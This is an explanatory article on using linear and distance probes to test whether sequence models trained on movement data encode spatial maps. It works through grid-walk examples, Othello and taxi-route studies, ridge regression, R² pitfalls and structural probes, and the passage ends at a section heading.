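# Linear and distance probes for spatial maps in sequence models trained on transitions

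## Models trained on moves, and what it would mean for them to hold a map

A sequence model is a neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Researchers can train one only on records of movement (where an agent was, what it did and where it arrived), without showing it a map. Linear probes and distance probes test whether the trained network still encodes the layout of the space. A linear probe tries to compute a place's coordinates as weighted sums of the network's internal numbers. A distance probe checks whether places that are close together on the map also have internal numbers that are close together. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and most of it concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

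### A walk written as tokens

Suppose nine places lie on a 3 by 3 grid:

```
a  b  c
d  e  f
g  h  i
```

An agent starts at a, moves east to b, south to e, and east to f. A sequence model receives this walk as seven tokens, or separate symbols: a EAST b SOUTH e EAST f. In next-token prediction, the network receives the start of such a sequence and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the token that did follow slightly more probable. After "a EAST b SOUTH e EAST", a well-trained network should give f nearly all the probability. After f, the best it can do is spread the probability over NORTH, SOUTH and WEST, since there is nothing east of f.

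Each token enters a transformer as a list of numbers, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from a running vector, the residual stream, and adding its own output back in. The vector at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The unembedding then turns the final vector into scores for the next token. Each position in the sequence has its own running vector, and an activation is that vector at one layer and position.

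The second EAST in the walk has the same embedding as the first, apart from a marker of its position in the sequence, and on its own it fits b, c, e, f, h and i equally well. Attention, the part of a layer that carries information from one position to another, must therefore bring over the preceding e, and some later step must turn "e, going east" into a preference for f. The activation at that token then contains something that picks out f, which could be an entry in a table of memorised moves or a point in an internal layout, one column to the right of e.

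### What the training data record

Transition data are training sequences that record moves through an environment. They come in three main forms. The sparsest lists only the actions, such as EAST SOUTH EAST, without the places. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used roughly this form. They converted Manhattan taxi rides into turn-by-turn directions and put the origin and destination first.

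In a space with edges, moves alone can greatly narrow down an agent's position. On a three-by-three grid, an agent that moves east, south and east again must end in the right-hand column, and the move south rules out the top row, so it is at f (middle row) or i (bottom row). If all nine starting places are equally likely and the agent picks evenly among its legal moves, the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of f. The best possible prediction for the next move is then 40% NORTH, 40% WEST, 20% SOUTH and 0% EAST. A network that predicts these probabilities correctly for walks of any length has to keep some running record of where the agent could be, even though its data contain no tokens for places.

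Alternating data keep both places and actions, as in the seven-token walk. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small transformers on walks of this form ("ab EAST cd SOUTH"), each 120 steps long on a 4 by 4 grid. Here the data announce the agent's position after every move, and the network's remaining job is to work out where the next move leads. (A common variant drops the actions and keeps the places: a b e f.)

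When the training data consists of isolated edges instead of walks, each example is a single connection, such as a to b or b to e, and the examples come in no particular order. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on this kind of data in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. Since a and f never occur in the same example, any relation between them inside the network must come from combining separate examples.

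The effect of the form of the data is generally hard to isolate, because experiments tend to change several things at once. In *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a simulated agent that follows written instructions in a grid world. One model was given the starting layout, the instruction and the actions, plus a view of the final state in half of its training. A probe recovered the agent's cell from this model's activations 99.5% of the time, against 10.2% for an untrained network. Another model was given only the actions, in a layout that never changed. Its probe was right 44.0% of the time, against 12.1% for always guessing the starting cell. Training on actions alone therefore put some information about location into the activations, though far less than training on the richer data did.

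Environments also differ in whether they stay the same from one sequence to the next. If a always lies west of b, the network can store that fact in its weights during training and use it before the first step of a new walk. Manhattan is a fixed environment of this kind. Baumgartner and colleagues instead reassigned the place names for every sequence, so "ab" might name a corner in one walk and a central cell in the next. An embedding therefore cannot store where "ab" lies, and any layout in the activations must come from the walk so far.

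Pretrained language models have the same task when a prompt contains a walk over arbitrary words. *ICLR* (2025), short for "in-context learning of representations", placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid and gave the model the words that a random walk visited. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) used the same task, on grids such as 5 by 5, to track how closely distances between the words' activations come to match distances on the grid as the walk gets longer.

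The two settings can give opposite results on the same problem. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a graph in which many separate paths start from one root, and the network had to name the first step towards a given endpoint. Networks that receive the graph in the prompt fail at this even when the graph is small, but networks that had memorised the edges in their weights succeeded on paths they had never seen in full, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. A finding about a memorised environment therefore may not apply to one that the network must infer from its prompt.

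### Legal moves without a map

Checking whether a network predicts legal moves is an obvious but weak test of whether it has learned the space. On an open grid, an agent can always reverse its last move, so a network that stores only that move and predicts its reverse will never predict an illegal move, even though it contains no representation of the grid's layout.

Baumgartner and colleagues found something close to this in their random-walk model. With only two or three steps of context, the model was 100% accurate but leaned heavily towards reversing its last move, so this perfect score is the weakest evidence of a map. At around 11 steps, it reversed less often and its accuracy had dropped to 71%. Beyond 30 steps, accuracy was back above 96% and the model had almost no preference for reversal.

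Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example. In their version of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a "model" that picks a column uniformly at random, with no information about the board, makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions. When a walk is given in a prompt, a network can also take a shortcut by copying a step that appeared earlier. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) labels a 3 by 3 grid with nine nouns, measures the probability that a model puts on valid neighbours, and indicates when such copying becomes possible.

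Even perfect accuracy would not settle whether a model holds a map. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every tic-tac-toe board, and that crediting the table with a model of the game would be unhelpful. Finding out whether a sequence model has stored such a table or a spatial layout requires examining its activations.

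### Four things "the model has a map" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model holds a map if its activations distinguish places, so that the vector for b differs reliably from the vector for h. An untrained network meets this condition whenever places have their own tokens, because each token starts with its own random embedding. Nine random vectors identify the nine places on the grid but contain no information about which of them are neighbours.

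A stronger meaning is that the network represents which places are connected, for example that b is adjacent to a and e but not to i. The grid has 12 connections, or 24 moves counting both directions, so a table with 24 entries can hold them all. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this kind of storage associative memory. In its simplest form, the score for place v following place u is Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where Φ(u) and Φ(v) are arbitrary, nearly perpendicular embeddings and the matrix W records which places are connected. They contrast it with geometric memory, where the score is Φ(u)·Φ(v) and the arrangement of the embeddings reflects the graph. Real networks could use associative memory, since the architectures in the study could fit every edge of small graphs even with the embeddings frozen at their random values.

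A table of connections does not encode coordinates, but if it represents nine places as perpendicular vectors, a weighted sum fitted to all nine can reproduce any coordinates, including scrambled ones. The claim that a model encodes coordinates is therefore meaningful only if a rule fitted on some places also works on others. When the vectors are perpendicular, fitting column and row on eight of them provides no information about the direction of the ninth, so the rule returns a default value for that place. If the activations encode column and row, the rule also gives the correct position for the ninth place.

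Coordinates can be present even when distances are wrong. Suppose each place is represented by three numbers: its column, its row, and a third that alternates between 0 and 10 like the colours of a chessboard. A probe can read the column and row perfectly by ignoring the third number. But when all three numbers are used, the Euclidean distance from a to its neighbour b is about 10.05, while the distance from a to the opposite corner i is only about 2.83.

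The four meanings also do not form a strict hierarchy. A wall between b and e removes the connection between them but leaves every coordinate unchanged. The straight-line distance from b to e is still 1, but the shortest path is now 3 steps. Whether activation distances "match the map" therefore depends on which map distance is used.

How well embeddings match a map also depends on the range of distances compared. For one large maze, *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) compares distances between learned embeddings with shortest-path distances, using a rank correlation (1 means both rank all pairs in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated). At the shortest planning horizon, the correlation was 0.95 for places at most eight steps apart and −0.01 for places farther apart. At a horizon of 256, it was 0.58 for near pairs and 0.97 for far pairs. Both sets of embeddings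 match the maze in part, the first locally and the second over long ranges.

Probe results also depend on the layer. In the middle of Baumgartner and colleagues' random-walk model, a linear probe read the coordinates with an R² of about 0.93 (R² is the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect). In the last layers, places clustered by affordance, the set of legal moves from a place, and the central cells, which allow all four moves, merged into one group. The 3 by 3 grid would hide this effect because its nine places have nine different sets of legal moves. Late layers have to produce the next prediction, which may be why their geometry shifts from places towards moves. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. In networks trained from scratch on lattice walks, it found that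 last-layer activations closely resembled the correct next-step predictions.

### What a probe is

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) defines a probe as a classifier or regressor that takes a network's internal activations as input and learns to predict some feature. The network's weights stay frozen while the probe trains. Researchers usually keep the probe simple, often a single weighted sum, because a powerful probe could compute the feature itself from raw traces of the input, so its success would show little about the network.

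A simple probe can still succeed trivially, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add three conditions. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function could read it from the input, "emergent" if none could read it from the output, and "causal" if it affects what the network produces. The alternating walk shows why the first two matter. Reading "b" from the activation at the token b only recovers the input. Reading "f" from the last layer at the second EAST only recovers the network's next prediction. As for causality, if the activation at f stands for a position, moving it towards c should remove NORTH from the predicted moves.

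### From board games to streets

Researchers first studied this question in board games, where the true state is always known. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on chess games written as pairs of squares, so that f1b5 moves a piece from f1 to b5. They could then give the model a game followed by "f1" and check which destination square it predicted. With enough training games, the predictions were highly accurate, but this method tests only the model's outputs.

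Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with 60 tokens for the 60 playable squares and no information about how the squares are arranged. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games could not explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game with one of the four possible opening moves. They then trained probes on the network's internal activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, not far from the about 27% they reached on an untrained network, while small nonlinear probes got down to 1.7%.

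Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could read the board from the Othello network's activations once the labels were changed. The network plays both colours in turn, and its activations mark a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white raised the probes' accuracy from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. The lower accuracy had made it seem that the network did not store the board linearly. In spatial work too, a failed probe may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong frame of reference. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiments to seven language models and concluded that all of them induce the board layout.

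Most of the Othello probes, though, decode what sits on a square rather than where the square lies. With spatial data, the target is location itself, as in the grid worlds of Yun and colleagues and of Baumgartner and colleagues. Researchers have also decoded geography from language models trained on ordinary text, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg caution that word co-occurrence statistics may already contain it. The Manhattan taxi models extended this work to a real street network, where outputs and activations supported different conclusions. Vafa and colleagues concluded from the routes that the models were far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of one of these models and found that they could decode intersections, streets and coordinates from them, although the activations group more by legal moves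 than by closeness on the map.

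## Predicting coordinates from activations with a linear probe

A coordinate probe is a linear regression. It takes activations recorded as the network processes walks and predicts the coordinates of the agent's place at each recorded moment. The regression is routine, and most potential mistakes are in the choice of activations, targets and test places.

### Fitting the probe

The researcher runs the trained network over many walks and saves the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. Researchers don't know in advance which layer represents position most clearly, so they usually fit a separate probe at every layer and report the results for all of them. The choice of token matters as much. In the walk a EAST b SOUTH e, the network has just received the name of the current place at the token e, while at SOUTH it still has to compute where the move leads. Names can also span several tokens.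 Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed the Llama-2 language models for the latitude and longitude of nearly 40,000 places around the world, using the last token of each name, where the network has received the whole name. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name made the readout noticeably worse.

A place that the agent visits 1,000 times yields 1,000 activations, which differ because the walks leading there differ. The researcher can keep them as separate rows or average them into one row per place. Averaging removes variation unrelated to the place, so it usually raises the score. But the score then measures how well the probe predicts coordinates from averaged activations, whereas the network computes with individual activations during a walk.

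The rows form a matrix A, with one column for each of the d numbers in an activation. The coordinates form a matrix Y with two columns. After centring both, Gurnee and Tegmark's method, ridge regression, finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The minimum has a closed form, in which I is the identity matrix:

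W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The penalty is there because an activation often contains more numbers than the map has places. Without the penalty, many sets of weights fit the training rows equally well, including some that depend on tiny, irrelevant variations. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ using only the training rows, by predicting each row from the others and keeping the value with the smallest error.

Suppose a network represents the place in column x and row y by just two numbers, h = (2x + 1, x + y). Columns and rows count from 0, starting at the top left of the 3 by 3 grid. Then a has the activation (1, 0), b has (3, 1) and d has (1, 1). With no penalty, these three places are enough to determine the probe:

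x = ½h₁ − ½

y = −½h₁ + h₂ + ½

Place f, in column 2 and row 1, has the activation (5, 3), and the formulas return 2 and 1. They are also exact for the other five places, although neither number in h is itself the row. A positive λ would pull every prediction slightly towards the middle of the grid.

### From R² to distances on the map

For one coordinate, with true values yᵢ, predictions ŷᵢ and mean ȳ,

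R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

R² can be negative on test data, which means the probe does worse than guessing the mean. Interpreting R² also requires a baseline, usually the same probe fitted to an untrained network.

R² measures error relative to the spread of the coordinates, so the same R² can correspond to very different errors in cells. At an R² of 0.93, the typical error is √0.07, or 26%, of the coordinate's standard deviation. On a 4 by 4 grid, that is about 0.3 of a cell, and rounding the prediction would usually give the right column. On a 100 by 100 grid, it is 7.6 cells, so the probe would recover the overall shape of the map but would not distinguish a place from dozens of its neighbours.

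In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a linear probe on the token embeddings of a transformer trained on orbits predicted both x and y with an R² of about 0.86, up from roughly 0 before training. The paper still calls this spatial map poor because the predicted positions scatter widely around the true ones. Different training settings produced a much better linear map, so the architecture was not what limited the first one.

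An error in cells or kilometres avoids this problem, but it can be misleading where places are unevenly spread. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that an error of 500 km matters far more on the US East Coast than in Siberia. They therefore also report a proximity error, which is the fraction of places whose predicted positions are closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted position is. Random predictions score 0.5, and lower is better.

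### Naming a place instead of locating it

Some studies train a classifier to predict the agent's place instead of its coordinates. Yun and colleagues did this with 36 possible cells and a small nonlinear network as the probe. The classifier receives no information about how the cells are arranged. Confusing a cell with its neighbour counts as much as confusing it with one in the opposite corner, and renumbering the cells would not change the accuracy. High accuracy therefore shows that the activations distinguish places, but not whether they encode the layout.

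A classifier also has far more weights to fit than a coordinate probe. In the Manhattan taxi model that Beckmann and colleagues studied, each activation has 1,600 numbers, so a linear classifier over the 4,516 intersections has about 7.2 million weights, compared with the probe's 3,200. A classifier can't predict a place that was missing from its training data, because it has no output for that place.

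Nearest-mean decoding removes the fitting step. The researcher averages the training activations at each place v into a mean c_v, and assigns a new activation h to the place with the closest mean. This rule is a linear classifier. Expanding ‖h − c_v‖² gives a ‖h‖² term that is the same for every v, so the closest mean is the one with the largest c_v·h − ½‖c_v‖². Subtracting the average over all places from c_v gives the mean-difference direction for place v.

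At layer 18 of the taxi model, nearest-mean decoding identified the current intersection correctly 99.7% of the time on new rides, slightly better than the trained classifier's 98.1%. In deeper layers, the classifier stayed accurate while nearest-mean decoding declined, likely because later layers add variation unrelated to position. A trained classifier can give that variation little weight, but nearest-mean decoding counts it fully when computing the distance to each mean.

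### New visits and held-out places

Unlike a classifier, a coordinate probe can predict a location for a place left out of its training data. It should be tested on such places, because a linear probe can fit the training coordinates even when the activations don't encode a layout. For example, if each place is represented by a vector perpendicular to all the others, the probe can fit any coordinates assigned to the training places but has no basis for predicting those of a new place.

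If the activations are (1, 0, 0, …) at place a, (0, 1, 0, …) at place b, and so on, ridge regression gives each place its own weight for x, equal to the place's deviation from the mean column divided by 1 + λ. As λ approaches 0, the probe's predictions become exact at every place in the fit. New visits to those places produce nearly the same activations, so the test score is also close to 1, however many new walks the researcher collects.

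If we leave place i, the bottom-right corner, out of the fit, its weight stays at 0 and the probe predicts the mean of the other eight places, (0.875, 0.875), instead of the correct (2, 2). When we leave out each of the nine places in turn, every prediction except the one for the centre falls slightly on the opposite side of the centre from the true place, and R² is −0.27. For h = (2x + 1, x + y), the same test gives an R² of exactly 1.

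Holding out a single place can still make the test too easy. Suppose the network has a separate direction for each column and each row, with no information about their order. When only the corner i is held out, the training data still includes its column at c and f and its row at g and h, so the probe predicts the corner's coordinates exactly. When the whole right-hand column is held out, the probe has no weight for that column and predicts a column coordinate of 0.5, halfway between the other two columns.

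Gurnee and Tegmark raise the same worry about the world map. If a language model had nearly perpendicular features, each marking membership of one country, a probe could weight each feature by the coordinates of that country's centre and place every city there. The model would then represent only which country a city is in, and the probe would supply the countries' locations. Testing on randomly held-out cities would not reveal this, because the training set would include other cities from the same countries.

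Gurnee and Tegmark therefore held out entire countries. For the largest Llama-2 model, the proximity error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, still far below the chance level of 0.5. For New York City, with whole boroughs held out, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not much better than chance. The probes tended to put a missing country in the correct direction relative to the others but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own and that the probe memorises the conversion into latitude and longitude. They accept that a hierarchy of membership features whose boundaries do not follow national borders could produce the same result.

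*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* uses a linear probe to predict coordinates from the activations of networks trained on movement. It averages the activations for each state of the walk and scores the probe on states held out from the fit. After the first attention block, R² was between 0.85 and 0.99 across all environments and network sizes.

### Which coordinates look linear

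The targets in that experiment were x/t, y/t and log t, where t is the number of moves so far, rather than x and y. The networks received only moves, and their first attention layer averaged over the past moves almost uniformly. Opposite moves had opposite vectors, so this average gives the average displacement per move, which is x/t and y/t. An agent three columns east of its start has x/t = 0.75 after four moves and 0.33 after nine. A linear probe cannot recover x from x/t when t varies, because it would have to multiply x/t by t. A probe for plain x, fitted to walks of mixed lengths, would therefore understate how well these networks encode position.

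*Grid Walkers* also ran the regression in reverse, predicting activations from x/t, y/t and log t, with an R² of 0.86 to 0.99. These three quantities therefore explain most of the variance in the activations. A forward probe could not show this, because it can succeed on a feature that makes up only a tiny part of the activation.

The Othello result has the same structure. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then m = c × p is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". If the activations encode m and p, recovering c requires multiplying them. A weighted sum of m and p can't recover c, because both average 0 over the two cases in which the disc is black and also over the two in which it is white. A nonlinear probe can compute the product.

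The 75% accuracy of the "black or white" probe has a simple explanation. Across a whole game, roughly half the squares are empty, and emptiness does not depend on whose turn it is. A probe that recognised empty squares perfectly and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score close to 75%. Nanda and colleagues also found support for their labelling inside the network, where some attention heads attend only to one player's moves.

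The same pattern appears outside two-player games, in a Sudoku model. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer on step-by-step solutions and probed it for the digit in each cell, but accuracy never rose above 80%. Linear probes on the middle layers were perfectly accurate when they instead predicted which digits could still go in each empty cell, or whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box. The network's linear code was therefore organized around rows, columns and boxes, the same units that Sudoku's rules apply to.

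Researchers must choose whether the probe predicts coordinates fixed to the environment or coordinates centred on the agent. If the agent can turn, converting between the two requires a rotation as well as a shift. How far ahead a landmark lies depends on its offset from the agent multiplied by the sine and cosine of the agent's heading, so a linear probe could fail to recover this distance even if the network encodes position and heading linearly.

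*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) compared the two frames in a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning to forage in a simulated arena. Ridge probes could decode the agent's position relative to its starting point, even 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, but probes for agent-centred position performed at chance. However, the network had also been trained to output the agent's position relative to the start. When the researchers removed that objective, the probes for this position fell to chance too.

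A researcher can try many targets until one works. A target found this way will tend to fit the data used to find it, so testing the probe on held-out places matters more.

### Random walks and shortest paths on 4 by 4 grids

Baumgartner and colleagues asked whether the kind of movement in the training data affects how a model encodes position. They trained three models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer with 124 million parameters. The first learned to continue random walks. The second received a walk that visited every place exactly once, followed by a start and a goal, and learned to produce a shortest path between them. The third began as a copy of the second and continued training with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as its context.

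In the random-walk model, a linear probe predicted a place's column and row from the activation at the place's name. R² was 0.15 at layer 1, rose through the early layers and levelled off at about 0.93 by layer 8. The probe's weight vectors for column and row were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04, and the paper concludes that the coordinate system is "genuinely Cartesian".

The cosine adds less evidence than that phrase suggests. Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.04. In the example h = (2x + 1, x + y), a linear probe can recover both coordinates perfectly even though the cosine between its two weight vectors is −0.45.

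The grouping by legal moves in late layers 11 and 12 is too coarse to identify most places, because the 16 places have only nine different sets of legal moves.

The shortest-path models had no comparable layout. In the one trained on complete tours, places that mirrored each other across the grid's horizontal midline had nearly identical activations. A linear probe for the row therefore could not separate the top row from the bottom row, although a probe for distance from the midline might succeed. In its early and middle layers, the fine-tuned model had a noisy grid that collapsed into columns by layer 12.

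To find where the network stores information from past moves, the researchers zeroed the activations of all earlier direction tokens at the input to one layer, keeping those of the latest direction and every place name. They then tested whether the random-walk model could close a loop, for example by naming the starting place after NORTH, WEST, SOUTH, EAST. For there-and-back loops of two moves, accuracy was already 100% with zeroing at layer 2. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, it was near 0% with zeroing in the early layers and 100% with zeroing at layer 8 or later.

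By layer 8, the network had moved the information it needed from the old direction tokens into other positions. The timing matches the peak in R², but the experiment does not show how the network encoded this information. It would survive the deletion equally well whether it was stored as a pair of coordinates or as sixteen unrelated codes, one for each cell. The shortest-path models recovered accuracy only gradually and still depended on the direction tokens in late layers.

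Another experiment located the first step of the computation. Copying layer 1's output at a direction token from one walk into another made the model follow the copied direction in 97.4% of trials, starting from its current place in the second walk.

The models' behaviour on larger grids fits the view that they learn something more general from random walks. The random-walk model predicted next steps on 5 by 5 grids with 98.3% accuracy. The model trained on complete tours completed 3.6% of the straight paths from one edge of a 5 by 5 grid to the other, and fine-tuning it on random walks raised this to 78%. The 98.3% is not directly comparable with the other two figures, because continuing a walk legally is easier than planning a shortest path.

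### What R² can mean with 16 places

Because every walk has new place names, the probe cannot have reached 0.93 by memorising a vector for each name. But the grid has only 16 cells, and Baumgartner and colleagues report no test that leaves any of them out when fitting the probe. If the network computed a separate perpendicular code for each cell and used the same codes whatever the names were, a probe fitted on all 16 cells would score just as well on new walks.

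Legal moves pose a more serious problem. At a place name, the next token is a direction, so the network's training task at exactly that point is to predict which moves are possible. Let W be 1 if the agent can go west and 0 if it cannot, and let E be the same for east. On a 4 by 4 grid, the formula

x̂ = 1.5 + 1.5W − 1.5E

gives 0 in the left-hand column, 3 in the right-hand column and 1.5 in both middle columns. The errors of half a cell in the middle columns leave an R² of 0.90. Weighting each cell by how often a random walk visits it lowers this to 0.87. A network whose activations contained only the legal moves would therefore come close to the observed 0.93, without distinguishing the two middle columns at all.

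On a 3 by 3 grid, x = 1 + W − E is correct for every cell, where W and E are 1 if the move west or east is legal and 0 otherwise. The legal moves alone therefore determine each cell's position. This affects the paper's plots of the middle-layer layout, which use walks on 3 by 3 grids. The network probably keeps the central cells apart in its middle layers, since otherwise it could hardly name the right place at the end of long loops, but the R² is little evidence for this. Larger grids would show whether the probe is reading a map or only the legal moves, because the legal-moves formula, adjusted for size, reaches an R² of only 0.49 on a 10 by 10 grid.

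A probe is also likely to score less than 1 on a network that maps its environment perfectly, because early in a walk the data often do not yet determine the absolute column. On a 4 by 4 grid, for example, an agent that has visited only two neighbouring columns could be in any of three pairs of columns. The probe can then recover at best an average over the possibilities. Coordinates relative to the starting place would not have this limit.

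### A case where linear probes fell short

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a grid drawn in text, with walls, an agent and a goal, and asked for the next move. They recorded activations at the tokens at the end of the prompt and trained probes to predict what each cell contained. On 11 by 11 grids, a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer classified 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. They concluded that the model encodes the environment nonlinearly.

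The design of the linear probe makes that conclusion doubtful. So that one probe could serve every cell, Arghal and colleagues joined the coordinates (x, y) of the queried cell to the activation h. The linear probe's score for "agent" minus its score for "open" is then

s(x, y) = w·h + αx + βy + k

The activation is the same for every cell of a given grid, so w·h raises or lowers the scores of all the cells by the same amount. Along any row, s changes in equal steps, so its value at a cell between two others is the average of their values. If the probe scores "agent" above "open" at such a cell, it must do the same for at least one of the two neighbours.

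To identify the agent's true cell (x_A, y_A), a probe needs a score that peaks there, such as −(x − x_A)² − (y − y_A)². Expanding the squares produces the products x·x_A and y·y_A. A linear probe cannot form these products, even when x_A and y_A are perfectly readable from h, but a hidden layer can approximate them. The gap between 39.1% and 75.7% would therefore be expected whether or not the agent's position is linearly encoded. Fitting x_A and y_A directly from h would distinguish these two cases.

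The gap between the linear and nonlinear probes nearly vanished when Arghal and colleagues probed for the length of the shortest path to the goal, which did not require matching a queried cell to an encoded one. Before the model reasoned about its move, R² was 0.42 for the linear probe and 0.40 for the nonlinear one, although the nonlinear probe's average error was slightly smaller (3.16 steps against 3.40). Gurnee and Tegmark trained both kinds of probe to predict the same coordinates and also found little difference. In their largest model, R² on the world map was 0.911 for the linear probe and 0.926 for the nonlinear one.

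GPT-OSS-20B also had the entire grid in its prompt, one token per cell. The probes recovered a blurred summary of a map that the model had just received as text. Even on 15 by 15 grids, they placed the agent less than two steps from its true position on average. The experiment does not test whether a network can build such a map from transitions alone.

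## Comparing distances between activations with distances on the map

Before it predicts a position, a linear probe can enlarge some directions in the activations and ignore others. A distance probe in its simplest form has no such freedom. It takes the activations as they are. Let hᵢ be the activation for place i, usually an average over many visits, and let

Dᵢⱼ = ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

be the Euclidean distance between the activations for places i and j. Mᵢⱼ is the distance between the same two places on the map. All distance probes compare D with M, but some use every map distance and others use only the list of connected places.

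### Scoring the match

The usual score is a correlation over all pairs of places. Spearman's rank correlation sorts the pairs once by D and once by M, replaces each distance with its rank (r for D, s for M), and computes

ρ = Σ(r − r̄)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(r − r̄)² · Σ(s − s̄)² )

Spearman's correlation between the activation distances D and the map distances M is 1 if the two orders agree and about 0 if they are unrelated. Pearson's correlation applies the same formula to the distances themselves rather than their ranks, so it reaches 1 only if D rises linearly with M. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* correlates D with city-block distance, the number of columns plus the number of rows between two points, and calls the result distance correlation.

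A simpler test is a three-place classifier, which predicts whether A is nearer to B or to C. It picks B if D_AB is smaller than D_AC, and its score is the share of correct answers, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50%. A hundred places allow up to 485,100 such comparisons. High accuracy on easy comparisons, where B is next to A and C is across the map, can hide errors on comparisons where the two distances are similar, so it helps to report accuracy separately for small and large differences in map distance.

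Because both distances start at A, the classifier can still work when the map's scale varies from region to region. *ICLR* found such variation in a language model given a random walk over words on a grid. The grid in the activations was wider in the middle than at the edges, which the paper attributes to the walk visiting central words more often.

*VLD* (2025) reports an accuracy of this type for a robot-navigation system, measuring how often the system correctly picks which of two viewpoints is closer to a goal, with shortest-route length as the map distance. The score is based on the system's predicted distances to the goal, not on distances between activations.

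An adjacency classifier predicts that two places are connected if D is below some threshold. Accuracy is a nearly useless measure of this classifier on large maps. On a 10 by 10 grid, only 180 of the 4,950 pairs are connected, so always predicting "unconnected" is right 96.4% of the time. A better measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen connected pair has a smaller D than a randomly chosen unconnected one. The AUC requires no threshold and is 0.5 at chance.

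Dirichlet energy also uses only the connections. With Aᵢⱼ = 1 for connected places and 0 for all others, it is

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

A lower E is better, but E is also 0 if all places have the same activation. *ICLR* therefore repeated its analysis with standardised activations, which rule out this case. In the original analysis, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's next-word predictions became accurate. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* instead divides E by the same sum over all pairs. If D is unrelated to the connections, this normalised energy is about equal to the share of pairs that are connected. On a 3 by 3 grid, 12 of the 36 pairs are connected, so it would be about 0.33.

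Activations that copy the 3 by 3 grid exactly have a normalised energy of 0.11, the lowest possible, but activations that encode the column but not the row also score 0.11. On larger grids, the true map does not have the lowest energy. The true 4 by 4 grid scores 0.0375, and squeezing the outer columns and rows towards the middle lowers this to 0.0366. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect training on single connections to favour such low-energy arrangements. The energy is useful for watching a layout form over time, but a very low value does not guarantee an accurate map.

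### A probe that learns its own distance

In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which fits the distance to the data. They wanted to know whether a language model's activations for the words of a sentence encode its grammatical tree. Their probe multiplies the difference between two activations by a matrix B, and

d_B(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

is its prediction for the number of steps between the two words in the tree. Training adjusts B to make the average of |Mᵢⱼ − d_B(i, j)²| as small as possible. The researcher can then compute any of the scores above with d_B in place of D.

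The probe uses squared distance because it can match the number of steps between nodes in a tree. If each connection has its own direction of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, and each node's vector is the sum of the directions along the path from the root to that node, then the squared distance between two nodes equals the number of steps between them. The same construction works for a maze without loops.

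For places on a flat map, a structural probe is closely related to a coordinate probe. In the earlier example, the place in column x and row y has the activation h = (2x + 1, x + y). If B has the rows (½, 0) and (−½, 1), which are also the coordinate probe's weights in this example, then d_B equals the straight-line distance for every pair of places. In general, a two-row B trained to match squared straight-line distances learns to reproduce the map without using coordinates, although the result may be shifted, rotated or mirrored.

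Like the coordinate probe, the structural probe can fit any map of the training places if their activations are perpendicular. Plain distances avoid this problem because they have no fitted parameters. A learned distance can be tested only on pairs in which both places were held out.

### Codes on which the probes disagree

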